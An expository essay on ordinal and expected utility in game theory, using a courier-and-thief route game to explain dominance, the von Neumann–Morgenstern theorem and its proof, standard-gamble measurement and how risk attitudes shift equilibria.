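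The more the courier dreads a beating, the smaller the risk of one that makes her take the bridge for certain, so the thief can keep her undecided only by hardly ever being in the tunnel. He dreads an early delivery, which happens only when she takes the bridge and he is in the tunnel, so he will wait at the bridge for certain unless she hardly ever takes it. This is why she almost always takes the tunnel, even though it is where she can get hurt.

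The limit is not itself an equilibrium, because a thief who knew that the courier always took the tunnel would go there. There is also no equilibrium if both players consider only the worst possible outcome, a rule that likewise requires no utilities. Whenever the thief might be in either place, the courier takes the bridge for certain. The thief then waits on the bridge for certain, the courier moves to the tunnel, and the cycle begins again. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025) note in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* the general problem that equilibria can fail to exist when players respond to the minimum of a lottery.

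### Ruling out strategies instead

Someone who finds equilibrium too demanding can ask which pure strategies a sensible player might choose. Borgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, answers this for an observer who knows only the players' rankings. A strategy passes if it gives the highest average utility for some utility function consistent with the player's ranking and some belief about what the others will do. It is excluded exactly when, for every non-empty set of the others' choices, some pure strategy does at least as well against each choice in the set and better against at least one. That strategy can vary from set to set.

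Suppose the courier could also use a ford beside the bridge. A thief on the bridge would rob her there too, and otherwise she would arrive late. If the thief is in the tunnel, the bridge gives E and the ford gives L. If he is on the bridge, both give R. The bridge is therefore a better choice than the ford unless she is sure he is on the bridge, and then the tunnel is better than both. So the ford is never her best choice, whatever she believes and however she feels about risk. Neither of her original routes can be ruled out this way, since each is best against one of the thief's choices.

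The test compares a strategy only with pure strategies. When utilities are known, a mix can also exclude a strategy by doing better than it against every column. Conitzer gives two three-by-three games with the same rankings. In the second, an even mix of the middle and bottom rows does better than the top row against every column. In the first, that mix doesn't, and the top row is part of an equilibrium. An observer with only the rankings can't tell the two games apart, and so has to keep the top row in both.

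### When the answer is too large

The dominance equilibria fill half the square of possible pairs (p, q), and they differ widely in how often the parcel arrives. It arrives about 2 per cent of the time if p and q are both 0.99, and about 98 per cent of the time if p is 0.01 and q is 0.99. Both pairs are equilibria, so an insurer would learn almost nothing about how often parcels get through. A courier would learn only that she should take the bridge sometimes but not always, which is too vague to work as advice.

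One can defend the large set as the correct answer given so little information. Whether this defense works depends on who lacks the numbers. Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, distinguishes "ordinal" utility from the ordinal properties of "cardinal" utility, and studies only the latter. Suppose likewise that the courier and the thief have utilities, and that only the observer does not know them. Every pair in the half square is then the Nash equilibrium for some utilities consistent with the ranking, so dropping any pair would require an assumption about the gaps between utilities. The set also implies that the thief waits on the bridge more than half the time, which anyone with a record of his whereabouts could check.

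The reply is much weaker if the players have only a ranking. Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, object that a player who has no preference between an equilibrium strategy and some other reply "has no clear incentive not to deviate". Their objection concerns players who cannot compare some outcomes, but it applies equally to lotteries. Against a thief who waits on the bridge three days in four, a courier with p = 0.3 has no reason either to stay there or to move to p = 0.9. If she drifts to always taking the bridge, she has not switched to a lottery she ranks lower, but the pair is no longer an equilibrium.

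Kokkala and colleagues therefore give up on finding equilibria and only discard strategies. Their rule is more cautious than Borgers's, because a player discards a strategy only if a single alternative gives a better outcome against everything the others might do. The ford survives because it ties with the bridge when the thief is there. They prove that adding preferences where a player had none never brings a discarded strategy back. Adding preferences never creates new dominance equilibria either. In the courier game, moving from Le Roux's two comparisons per player to the full rankings removed half the square and added nothing. An analyst who starts with a ranking may therefore get too broad an answer, but will not miss an equilibrium that further comparisons would reveal.

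Sandomirskiy and colleagues narrow the set by requiring consistency across games. They first require only that a player never use a dominated action more often than the action that dominates it. In the courier game this would exclude only a quarter of the square. They then add "bracketing", under which players who face two unrelated games at once may treat each separately, so that solutions of the two games combine into a solution of the pair. If the solutions also don't depend on the players' names, the players must act as though they gave each lottery a number by the same rule in all games. The average is one such rule, though not the only one.

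This argument needs payoffs that can be added across games, and Sandomirskiy and colleagues say that ordinal utilities can't be. They get payoffs that can be added from preferences over combinations of outcomes. For instance, the courier would have to say whether she prefers an early delivery and a lost bet to a late delivery and a won bet, which we can't work out from her ranking of E, L, R and H.

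## Adding the assumptions that give expected utility

Suppose the courier does have a preference between any two lotteries she might face, including the bridge and the tunnel when the thief waits on the bridge three days in four. If her preferences satisfy certain assumptions, two numbers are enough to reconstruct them all. This result is the expected utility theorem, from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

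### Four conditions on preferences

We write p ≻ q if the player prefers lottery p to lottery q, p ~ q if she finds them equally good, and p ≿ q if either holds. The mixture λp + (1 − λ)r is the lottery that gives each outcome λ times its chance under p plus (1 − λ) times its chance under r. The theorem needs four conditions, or axioms. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, gives Niels Erik Jensen's version of them, with completeness and transitivity combined into one axiom.

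- Completeness: for any p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, there are chances α and β, strictly between 0 and 1, such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.
- Independence: if p ≻ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r for every lottery r and every λ strictly between 0 and 1.

Completeness requires a player to have a view on every pair of lotteries, so a player who relies on stochastic dominance alone violates it. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, which can arise when a player always prefers the lottery less likely to bring regret.

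Continuity rules out treating one outcome as infinitely more important than another. The thief who compares the chances of his best outcome first violates it, because however small β is, he never prefers a certain R to a gamble between H and E. Fishburn calls continuity more "a concession to our system of real numbers" than a requirement of rationality, but he also sees some common sense in the idea that if p is better than q, a small enough risk of something worse shouldn't reverse the preference.

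Independence requires that a part shared by two lotteries not affect how the remaining parts compare. The quantile method, which compares lotteries by one representative outcome each, violates it. With h at 1/2, the courier prefers L to R. Now suppose two new lotteries each give her a beating with probability 0.6, and otherwise one gives her L and the other R. Both have the representative outcome H, so the method makes her indifferent, but independence requires her to prefer the lottery with L.

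In the usual defence of independence, as Fishburn describes it, the lottery has two stages. A first draw decides whether the courier gets the beating. If she does, it makes no difference which lottery she chose. If she doesn't, she gets L or R, and she prefers L. So she has a reason to choose the lottery with L and no reason to choose the other. This defence assumes that she cares only about the final chances, not how many draws produce them. The notation λp + (1 − λ)r builds in the same assumption, because it records only the final chances. A player who enjoys or dreads suspense might reject that assumption.

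### The proof

We assume that there are finitely many outcomes and that the player prefers the best, b, to the worst, w. (If she finds them all equally good, any constant will serve as her utility.) For the courier, b is E and w is H. A reference gamble is a lottery that gives b with some probability and w otherwise.

The first step is to show that a reference gamble with a higher chance of b is better. For example, an 80 per cent gamble is better than a 50 per cent one. Getting b for certain is the same as having a half chance of b plus another half chance of b. By independence, replacing one of these halves with w makes the lottery worse, so b is better than the 50 per cent gamble. The 80 per cent gamble is the same lottery as a 60 per cent chance of b and a 40 per cent chance of playing the 50 per cent gamble, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. By independence again, replacing that 60 per cent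 chance of b with a 60 per cent chance of playing the 50 per cent gamble makes the lottery worse. The result is the 50 per cent gamble itself, so the 80 per cent gamble is better. The same argument works for other pairs of chances.

The next step is to find, for each outcome, a reference gamble that is exactly as good. The courier prefers a late delivery to the gamble when the chance of E is 0, and prefers the gamble when the chance is 1. Raising the chance always improves the gamble, so her preference switches at a single point c in between. She must be indifferent at c. If she preferred the gamble there, continuity would allow a little extra risk of H without changing her preference. The gamble would then be better than L with a chance of E below c, which contradicts the choice of c. The same reasoning shows that she can't prefer L at c. We define u(L), the utility of late delivery, as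 c. Doing the same for the other outcomes gives u(R), u(E) = 1 and u(H) = 0.

We now want to replace each outcome in a lottery with its reference gamble. This requires a version of independence for indifference: if p ~ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ~ λq + (1 − λ)r. Fishburn derives it from the other conditions. Suppose p and q are equally good and both better than r, but the player prefers λq + (1 − λ)r to λp + (1 − λ)r. By the argument of the previous step, we can mix enough r into q to get a worse lottery q′ for which λq′ + (1 − λ)r and λp + (1 − λ)r are equally good. But p is as good as q and therefore better than q′, so independence makes λp + (1 − λ)r better than λq′ + (1 − λ)r, which is a contradiction. Similar arguments cover the other cases.

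After the replacement, every lottery has become a reference gamble. If lottery p gives outcome x with chance p(x), the total chance of the best outcome is

U(p) = Σ p(x)u(x),

which is the average utility of p. By the first step, the player prefers whichever lottery has the higher total.

Suppose the courier finds a late delivery as good as an 80 per cent chance of E and a 20 per cent chance of H, and a robbery as good as a 30 per cent chance of E and a 70 per cent chance of H. If the thief is on the bridge three days in four, the bridge gives a robbery with chance 3/4 and E with chance 1/4. This is as good to her as a reference gamble with chance 3/4 × 0.3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.475 of E. The tunnel gives a late delivery with chance 3/4 and H with chance 1/4, which is as good as a reference gamble with chance 3/4 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.6 of E. So she prefers the tunnel, and we can work this out without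 asking her to compare the two routes.

Conversely, a player who ranks lotteries by the average of fixed numbers assigned to the outcomes satisfies all four conditions. Completeness and transitivity hold because averages are numbers. Continuity and independence hold because mixing two lotteries mixes their averages in the same proportions.

### Zero, unit and other people

Giving E the number 1 and H the number 0 was a choice of scale. Suppose another function v also has averages that rank lotteries as the courier does. Since L is as good as its reference gamble, v(L) must be 0.8v(E) + 0.2v(H). The same goes for every outcome, so

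v(x) = v(w) + [v(b) − v(w)] × u(x).

Once we pick v(b) and v(w), with v(b) > v(w), all the other utilities are fixed. Utilities are therefore unique up to a choice of zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Ratios of gaps between utilities are the same on every such scale. For this courier, the gap between late delivery and robbery is always two and a half times the gap between early and late delivery. But the ratio of one utility to another can change with the scale. On the first scale, late delivery has more than twice the utility of robbery. Adding 1 to every number makes those utilities 1.8 and 1.3, a ratio of only about 1.4.

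Each player's scale has its own zero and unit. Multiplying all the thief's utilities by a thousand changes none of his preferences, so comparing his numbers with the courier's can't show whether he gains more from a robbery than she loses. Adding the two players' utilities is equally meaningless without some further principle for matching the scales.

Players who rank the outcomes in opposite orders need not have opposite utilities. Suppose the thief's utilities are 1 for H, 0.5 for R, 0.2 for L and 0 for E, and each player compares robbery for certain with a gamble that has a 40 per cent chance of an early delivery and a 60 per cent chance of a beating. The courier's utility is 0.3 for the robbery and 0.4 for the gamble, while the thief's is 0.5 for the robbery and 0.6 for the gamble. Both prefer the gamble, even though they disagree about every pair of outcomes. Their preferences over lotteries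 would be exact opposites only if the thief's utilities for R and L were 0.7 and 0.2. A game is zero-sum if, on suitable scales, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so opposite rankings of the outcomes are not enough to make a game zero-sum.

### What the utilities add to the ranking

The theorem starts with preferences over all the lotteries and shows that, if they meet the four conditions, one number per outcome is enough to represent them. It does not derive those preferences from a ranking of outcomes. The courier's 80 and 30 per cent came from her attitude to particular gambles, and nobody could have worked them out from the order E, L, R, H.

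With n ranked outcomes and no ties, each player needs n − 2 numbers beyond the ranking, because the best and worst outcomes get utilities of 1 and 0 by convention. The courier and the thief each have four outcomes, so each needs two numbers. A student choosing between projects that can earn an A, a B or a C needs one, the utility of a B. A player with only two outcomes needs none, which is why a ranking is enough to solve matching pennies.

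The ranking restricts the two numbers to 1 > u(L) > u(R) > 0. If we plot u(L) against u(R), the pairs that satisfy this fill a triangle. If we know only the courier's ranking, her pair could be anywhere in the triangle, and one lottery stochastically dominates another when it has the higher expected utility at every point there. Her preferences over lotteries determine which point is hers.

If the courier only ranks the outcomes and has no preferences between gambles, the theorem doesn't apply to her. An analyst can still assign her two numbers, but they will reflect the analyst's assumptions.

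### How games came to end in numbers

Numerical utility is much older than game theory. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing a gamble by the average subjective value of its prizes rather than the average amount of money. He argued that an extra coin is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. This could explain why merchants insure their cargoes even though they know the insurer expects to profit.

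Bernoulli's formula looks the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but Fishburn stresses that the utilities mean different things. In Bernoulli's approach, the sum of money whose utility is halfway between those of $0 and $100 is the sum x for which you prefer $100 to x as strongly as you prefer x to $0. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's, it is the sum you would find exactly as good as a coin toss between $0 and $100. Someone could consistently give $40 as the first sum and $30 as the second. By the early twentieth century, many economists had stopped believing that strength of preference could be measured and held that utility represented only the order of a person's preferences.

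Game theory began without settling this dispute. In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, von Neumann (1928) counted roulette, chess and almost any event that affects its participants as games. His formal definition, however, required each player's gain to be a real number and all the gains to sum to zero. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes how he then eliminated chance events, such as the deal of the cards, by replacing each player's gain with its expected value. Von Neumann argued that probability theory made this fully acceptable, but a player can use probability theory to compute the average without having any reason to care about it.

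In their 1944 book, von Neumann and Morgenstern openly acknowledged such shortcuts. They called their standpoint on utility "mainly opportunistic", because measuring it was not the problem they wanted to solve. They assumed that everyone in the economy wants money, and that money is identical, even as a quantity, with whatever satisfaction each person is after. But they defended the use of numbers. To critics who said that economics lacked the measurements for a mathematical theory, they replied that physicists had once been in a worse position with heat, and that precise measurements of heat and temperature had resulted from the theory.

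The book also contained the axioms for utility, but the proof appeared only in the second edition, in 1947. Fishburn adds that the original axioms implicitly treated equally good lotteries as the same lottery, which the second edition made explicit. The theory took about a decade to be widely understood, partly because economists already used the word "utility" for a feeling of satisfaction. The economist William Baumol's phrase "the cardinal utility which is ordinal" describes what was new. The only inputs are judgments about which of two lotteries is better, but the output is a scale on which gaps can be compared.

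### Mixing things other than lotteries

In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor showed that the theorem doesn't depend on probabilities. They worked with mixture sets, which are collections of things with a rule for mixing them. For any x and y in the collection and any λ from 0 to 1, the collection also contains a mixture of λ parts x and 1 − λ parts y. The rule must meet three conditions. A mixture of all x and no y is x. The order of the ingredients makes no difference. Mixing a mixture of x and y with more y multiplies the proportions, so if half of a mixture is y and the other half is itself half x and half y, the whole is one quarter x.

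Lotteries form a mixture set. A radio channel's possible schedules also form one, where mixing means dividing up the airtime. For lotteries, the rule about multiplying proportions is the assumption that only the final chances matter.

Herstein and Milnor's axioms, which Qin and Shubik (2015) restate, first require a complete and transitive ranking of everything in the mixture set. Their independence axiom covers only half-and-half mixtures and only indifference. If x and z are equally good, then a half-and-half mixture of x and y is as good as a half-and-half mixture of z and y. A stronger continuity axiom makes up for this limited scope. If a sequence of mixtures of x and y are all at least as good as z, and their proportions approach a limit, the mixture at that limit is also at least as good as z. Denti (2015) explains in *Expected Utility* that this axiom was meant to state continuity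 through mixing alone, without first defining what it means for two lotteries to be close together.

This bears on Le Roux's complaint that expected outcomes are not outcomes. The courier can have preferences about a combination of three-eighths of a robbery and an eighth of an early delivery even if the combination is not an event. It is enough that such combinations can be mixed and that she can compare them. Herstein and Milnor removed the need for probabilities, but she still has to supply preferences over mixtures.

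### Lotteries that the game can produce

The proof uses preferences over all lotteries on the outcomes, but the courier game can't produce all of them. Because the two players randomise separately, the chance of R times the chance of H always equals the chance of E times the chance of L, since both products are p(1 − p)q(1 − q). The players therefore can't produce an even chance of R or H, because 1/2 × 1/2 is not 0 × 0. To do so, they would have to coordinate so that they always met, half the time on the bridge and half in the tunnel.

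*Axioms for expected utility in n-person games* (Fishburn, 1976) starts from this mismatch. The standard axioms assume that any mixture of two available lotteries is also available, which is generally false of the lotteries that mixed strategies produce. The replacement step in the proof shows why this could matter. If both players use both strategies, all four outcomes are possible. Replacing only R with its reference gamble gives a lottery in which E, L and H are possible but R is not, and no pair of strategies produces such a lottery.

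Fishburn therefore states axioms for a player's preferences over profiles of mixed strategies. They hold exactly when the player ranks profiles by average utility. This average is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each player's probabilities when the other players' mixes are fixed. The utilities are again unique except for the choice of zero and unit. *Multilinear Expected Utility* extends the result to players who can mix over infinitely many strategies, without requiring the utilities to be bounded.

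Even this requires comparisons that the courier never has to make in the game. She must say, for example, whether she prefers taking the bridge against a thief who is usually there to taking the tunnel against a thief who tosses a coin, although she can choose only her own route. *Expected Utility in Two-Person Games* (1979) starts only with each player's preferences over his or her own mixes, given each mix the opponent might use. The main result gives the exact conditions under which one table of numbers represents both players' preferences, with one player wanting a high average and the other a low one. The paper then uses this result to obtain axioms for general two-person games.

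The courier's preferences over her own strategies reveal less about her than preferences over all lotteries would. With utilities of 0.8 for L and 0.3 for R, she takes the bridge when q is below 2/3 and the tunnel when it is above. She would switch at the same point if her utilities were 0.7 and 0.2, because only the gap between them affects it. Her preferences over her own strategies therefore determine this gap but not the two utilities themselves. The gap is enough to find an equilibrium, since an equilibrium depends only on when each player would want to switch.

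These results all take the probabilities as known. In a real game, the courier has to judge where the thief will be, and he is trying to outguess her. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994), in *A Neo²-Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, address this by deriving a player's utilities together with the value of a zero-sum game, which is the average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

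### Keeping the outcomes in view

Morris and Takahashi (2012), in *Games in Preference Form and Preference Rationalizability*, argue against replacing the outcomes in the table with the players' utilities. They propose writing a game in "preference form", which keeps the rule that turns actions into outcomes separate from the description of the players' preferences. Le Roux also separates the two, but Morris and Takahashi assume expected utility.

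In their example, Ann and Bob can go to an old restaurant, try a new one or stay at home. Each finds the old restaurant exactly as good as a 4/5 chance of the new one and a 1/5 chance of staying at home, so we can give the old restaurant a utility of 12, the new one 15 and staying at home 0. If both say yes, they go to the new restaurant, and if both say no, they go to the old one. If they disagree, they have a 2/3 chance of going to the new restaurant and a 1/3 chance of going to the old one, for an expected utility of 14. Ann seems bound to say yes, because it gives her 15 instead of 14 if Bob says yes, and 14 instead of 12 if he says no.

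But the 15 is an average over things Ann doesn't know about the new restaurant. Suppose she thinks Bob is equally likely to say yes or no, and that his answer is a clue to what the restaurant is worth to her. It is worth 30 if he says yes and 0 if he says no, so her overall utility for it is still 15. Saying yes now gives her 30 if Bob says yes and 4 if he says no, for an average of 17. Saying no gives her 24 and 12, for an average of 18. So she should say no, even though that looked like a mistake in the table of 15s, 14s and 12s.

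Morris and Takahashi show that the same preference-form game can correspond to more than one table of payoffs, and that these tables can imply different answers about which actions a rational player might take. They also show that the equilibria are the same in the preference-form game and the two payoff versions they consider, so someone who only wants the equilibria can use numerical payoffs. The example matters more to someone asking, as Borgers does, which actions a sensible player might choose. Utilities measured from lotteries with stated odds don't show whether a player would value an outcome differently after learning what the opponent had done.

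### Is the explanation circular?

Suppose we explain the courier's choice of the tunnel by saying that it had the higher average utility. Her utilities summarize her preferences among lotteries, and the two routes are lotteries, so we seem to have said that she chose the tunnel because she prefers it.

The answer is indeed empty as an explanation of that one choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded something close to this when they wrote that they had "practically defined numerical utility" as the thing it is legitimate to average. But they rejected the view that utility and preference have no observable consequences, and compared these notions with force, mass and charge in physics. The comparison is fair. We learn an object's mass from how it behaves on a scale, and although the mass doesn't then explain that behaviour, it helps us predict what the object will do elsewhere.

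The courier's two answers, 80 and 30 per cent, likewise let us predict that she will take the bridge whenever the thief is there less than two days in three. We can also predict that she will find a robbery as good as a 37.5 per cent chance of a late delivery and a 62.5 per cent chance of a beating, since 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. Neither prediction repeats anything she told us. If she says 50 per cent instead of 37.5, either she has made a mistake or her preferences violate the axioms. Fishburn reports that people's considered judgments often violate the axioms in systematic ways, which could not happen if the theory were true by definition.

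The charge has more force against the theorem as a source of advice. Odelstad (1995) discusses Per-Erik Malmnäs's argument that neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms nor any other existing set provides a formal foundation for the principle of maximising expected utility. On Bernoulli's view, the courier could first measure how much she values each outcome and then ask whether the average is the right guide to action. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has no such separate measurement. Suppose she gives the answers 80 and 30, and still prefers the bridge against a thief who is there three days in four. The theorem shows that she can't keep both answers, that preference and all four axioms, but it doesn't show which of them she should give up.

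## Measuring utilities, solving the game and testing the answer

An analyst can measure the courier's utilities with the reference gambles from the proof of the theorem, which give an early delivery with probability x and a beating otherwise. We write l for her utility from a late delivery and r for her utility from a robbery, with E at 1 and H at 0 as before. For the thief, H is at 1 and E is at 0, and we write a for his utility from a robbery and b for his utility from a late delivery.

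### Asking for equivalent chances

Health economists call this method the standard gamble. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, used it with 99 students in Rotterdam, who imagined reaching 50 in perfect health and then catching a disease that would affect their remaining 20 years. The students chose between living with the disease and taking a gamble that would lead to either full health or immediate death. They made four such choices for each state of health instead of naming x outright, because people answer more consistently when they choose.

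Suppose the courier's true figures are 0.8 and 0.3, as in the earlier examples. She prefers a late delivery when x is 50 or 75 per cent, and the gamble when x is 87.5 or 81.25 per cent. After these four choices, the analyst knows that l is between 0.75 and 0.8125, and after four more, that r is between 0.25 and 0.3125.

Different ways of measuring a person's utilities give different answers, which would not happen if expected utility theory described people accurately. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier work in which the utility of a single state of health ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on the procedure. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985), Hershey and Schoemaker compared two procedures. They asked each subject which certain outcome was as good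 as a given gamble, and also what chance would make a gamble as good as a given certain outcome. The questions about chances gave systematically higher utilities. The courier can answer only questions about chances, because there is no continuous range of outcomes between a late delivery and a robbery for her to choose from.

Bleichrodt and colleagues explain the discrepancies with prospect theory, a descriptive theory of how people choose under risk. A courier who is offered a late delivery for certain tends to treat it as what she already has. An early delivery then feels like a gain and a beating like a loss, and losses loom larger. She also distorts the chances, overrating small ones and underrating large ones. If she says x, the corrected utility is

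w⁺(x) / [w⁺(x) + λw⁻(1 − x)],

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights she gives to the chance of a gain and of a loss, and λ measures how much more heavily losses count. An often-cited experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a median λ of 2.25. With their median weights, an 80 per cent chance of a gain counts as about 0.61 and a 20 per cent chance of a loss as about 0.26. The courier's 0.8 then becomes 0.61/(0.61 + 2.25 × 0.26), or about 0.51, and her 0.3 becomes 0.19. If the thief said 0.5 and 0.2, his corrected figures are 0.29 and 0.15.

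These corrections are large and use other people's medians, but individuals vary widely, so Lipman and colleagues measured each student's own distortions. Before correction, the standard gamble gave significantly different results from a method that asks how many years of life people would give up for full health. After correction, the differences were no longer significant for any of the three health states they studied. That is encouraging, but the correction also treats part of what the courier said as error. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes a procedure in which the analyst fits a model that includes the distortions, then keeps only the utilities when giving advice. If she really does mind losses more than gains, the advice will be based on preferences slightly different from hers.

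Comparing lotteries only with other lotteries, never with a certain outcome, avoids some of the trouble. McCord and de Neufville proposed this in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986). The courier might compare a 35 per cent chance of a late delivery with some chance of an early one, where failure means a beating in both cases. If 28 per cent makes them equally good, l is 0.28/0.35 = 0.8. Bleichrodt and colleagues used 35 per cent because people distort chances of about that size very little. Of the five procedures they tried, the three that involved a certain outcome disagreed with one another, and all three gave higher utilities than the two that compared lotteries with lotteries. Those two were consistent with expected utility.

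### From utilities to probabilities

As before, q is the probability that the thief waits on the bridge and p the probability that the courier takes it. On average the bridge gives her qr + (1 − q), and the tunnel gives her ql. Both players use both of their strategies in any equilibrium of this game, and she will do that only if the two averages are equal. So

qr + 1 − q = ql, which gives q = 1/(1 + l − r).

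The thief's average is pa + (1 − p)b on the bridge and 1 − p in the tunnel. Setting these equal gives

p = (1 − b)/(a + 1 − b).

If the courier's utilities are 0.8 and 0.3 and the thief's are 0.5 and 0.2, q is 2/3 and p is 8/13 (about 0.62). The parcel arrives 46 per cent of the time. The courier's expected utility at equilibrium is 0.53, so she finds it as good as a lottery with a 53 per cent chance of an early delivery and a 47 per cent chance of a beating.

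Other utilities with the same rankings give very different answers.

| Player | Utilities | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | l = 0.9, r = 0.1 | q ≈ 0.56 |
| Courier | l = 0.6, r = 0.5 | q ≈ 0.91 |
| Thief | a = 0.9, b = 0.8 | p ≈ 0.18 |
| Thief | a = 0.2, b = 0.1 | p ≈ 0.82 |

When q is 0.91, the parcel arrives 76 per cent of the time if p is 0.18 and 24 per cent of the time if p is 0.82.

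The courier's utilities determine the thief's equilibrium probability, and the thief's utilities determine hers. If the courier came to mind late deliveries less, the tunnel would become more attractive to her, but her equilibrium probability p would not change. The thief would spend just enough more time in the tunnel to make her indifferent again.

*The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games* (Engelmann and Steiner, 2006) applies this to risk aversion when the outcomes are sums of money. When a player becomes more risk-averse, the opponent's equilibrium mix changes, often in a way that makes the player's riskier action more attractive. If all the payoffs are drawn at random from the same distribution, a small increase in risk aversion raises the player's average winnings in more than three-quarters of games with a mixed equilibrium. Real players may not behave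 this way. In experiments on games, the economist Evan Calford found that both people's own attitudes to uncertainty and their opponents' attitudes affected what they did.

A courier can guarantee herself her equilibrium utility without knowing the thief's utilities. If she takes the bridge with probability l/(1 + l − r), which is 8/15 or about 0.53, her average utility is 0.53 wherever he waits. Someone predicting how often parcels arrive does need to measure his utilities.

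### Which changes of utility matter

Changing the zero or the unit of a player's utility scale does not change the equilibria, because it does not change which average is higher. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (2026) uses this freedom to avoid a rounding problem. It measures the utilities of six states, of which death is the lowest, and reports them on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for the best state. But it computes them on a scale where the second-worst state has the value 1, because very risk-averse answers would otherwise push most of the utilities so close to 1 that rounding could make them look equal.

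Equilibria also stay the same if we add to a player's utility an amount that depends only on what the other players do. Suppose a friend buys the courier dinner whenever the thief waits on the bridge, whichever route the courier takes, and this adds 0.5 to her utility for R and for L. Late delivery with dinner is now worth 1.3, more than early delivery without dinner, so even her ranking has changed. But q is still 2/3, because the dinner adds the same amount to both routes. For the same reason, only the gap between l and r matters for q.

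Tewolde and Conitzer, in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, consider rules that change a game's utilities one at a time and may differ between players and between cells. They prove that the only such rules that preserve the equilibria of every game multiply each player's utilities by a positive constant and add amounts that depend only on the other players' actions. Other changes may preserve the equilibria of a particular game, and any change that keeps the players' rankings preserves the pure equilibria of every game. Tewolde (2021), in an earlier paper of the same name, relates the result to Hammond's observation that play depends on the preferences behind the utilities and not on the numbers. In the dinner example, the courier acts on her preferences between her own routes, and the change in utilities leaves those preferences the same at each value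 of q.

Measurement errors are rarely so harmless. In the courier game their effect is limited, since an error of 0.06 in l moves q by about 0.03. Conitzer's two three-by-three games with the same rankings, discussed earlier, are much more sensitive to them. Here is the first game, with the row player's utility first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 9 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
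| **Middle** | 7.8, 6 | 9.1, 6 | 6, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 8.1, 6 | 8.8, 6 | 7, 7 |

In one equilibrium, the row player chooses Top and the column player tosses a fair coin to choose between Left and Centre. This is worth 8.5 to the row player and 9 to the column player. Any probability of Left between 1/3 and 2/3 also gives an equilibrium. In the second game, the row player's four utilities for Middle and Bottom against Left and Centre are each 0.1 higher. The only remaining equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which is worth 7 to each player.

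As we raise those four utilities together, the range of suitable mixes shrinks from both ends, and it vanishes once the increase passes 0.05, about half of one per cent of the row player's scale. Four choices in a standard gamble leave an interval of about 6 per cent, so they can't rule out an error that small.

The consequences can be worse than a drop from 8.5 to 7. Conitzer imagines the row player picking Top, believing they are in the first game, while the column player picks Right, believing they are in the second. Both get 0. The column player's utilities are the same in both games, so checking them wouldn't reveal which game they are in.

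### Attitudes to risk

In *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, Weinstein (2016) keeps each player's preferences over pure outcomes fixed and varies only their attitude to risk. A strategy is rationalisable if a player can justify it as a best reply to some belief about what the others will do, where the others also choose only strategies they can justify in this way. Weinstein shows that the set of rationalisable strategies never loses a member when players become more risk-averse and never gains one when they become more risk-loving.

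For example, suppose an examiner will set one of two topics. A student who revises only the right topic gets an A, one who revises only the wrong topic gets a C, and one who revises both gets a B. If the utilities are 1 for an A, 0.4 for a B and 0 for a C, choosing a topic by coin toss gives an expected utility of 0.5 whichever topic is set, so no belief about the examiner justifies revising both. Taking the square root of every utility makes the student more risk-averse. The utility of a B rises to 0.63 while the other two stay the same, and revising both becomes the best reply to an examiner who is equally likely to set either topic.

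The reason is that greater risk aversion can only make a mix less attractive compared with a definite result. If a mix beats a strategy against everything the opponents might do after players become more risk-averse, it must have beaten that strategy before. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *The comparative statics of dominance*, show that this holds even if risk aversion rises by different amounts for different actions of the opponents. Conversely, they show that, apart from some degenerate cases, a change of utility that never rules out a previously undominated strategy, in any game, must make the player at least as risk-averse against each action of the opponents. If only pure strategies can rule out other strategies, as in Borgers's test, the attitude to risk doesn't matter and the order of the outcomes is enough.

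Weinstein also looks at extreme attitudes to risk. In almost all two-player games, every equilibrium is then close to a pure profile, and the players' preferences over pure profiles determine which profiles these are. We can see this in the courier game by raising all the utilities to the same positive power. A power below 1 makes both players more risk-averse and a power above 1 makes them more risk-seeking, but utilities of 0 and 1 and the rankings of outcomes don't change.

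| Power | p | q | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.92 | Late delivery, 79% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | Robbery, 41% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.90 | Robbery, 90% |

Very cautious players end up with late deliveries nearly all the time, and reckless players end up with robberies. Neither outcome is a pure equilibrium, so the players always randomise at least a little. The thief's probability rises as the players become either more cautious or more reckless, because the gap between l and r shrinks as both approach 1 or both approach 0.

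### Opposite rankings and zero-sum games

The courier game is not zero-sum, even though the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders. With the utilities above, both players would prefer a binding agreement to playing the game. In equilibrium, her average utility is 0.53 and his is 0.38. If they could bind themselves to a lottery with a 57 per cent chance of an early delivery and a 43 per cent chance of a beating, she would average 0.57 and he would average 0.43. No such agreement exists in a zero-sum game, because any gain for one player is a loss for the other.

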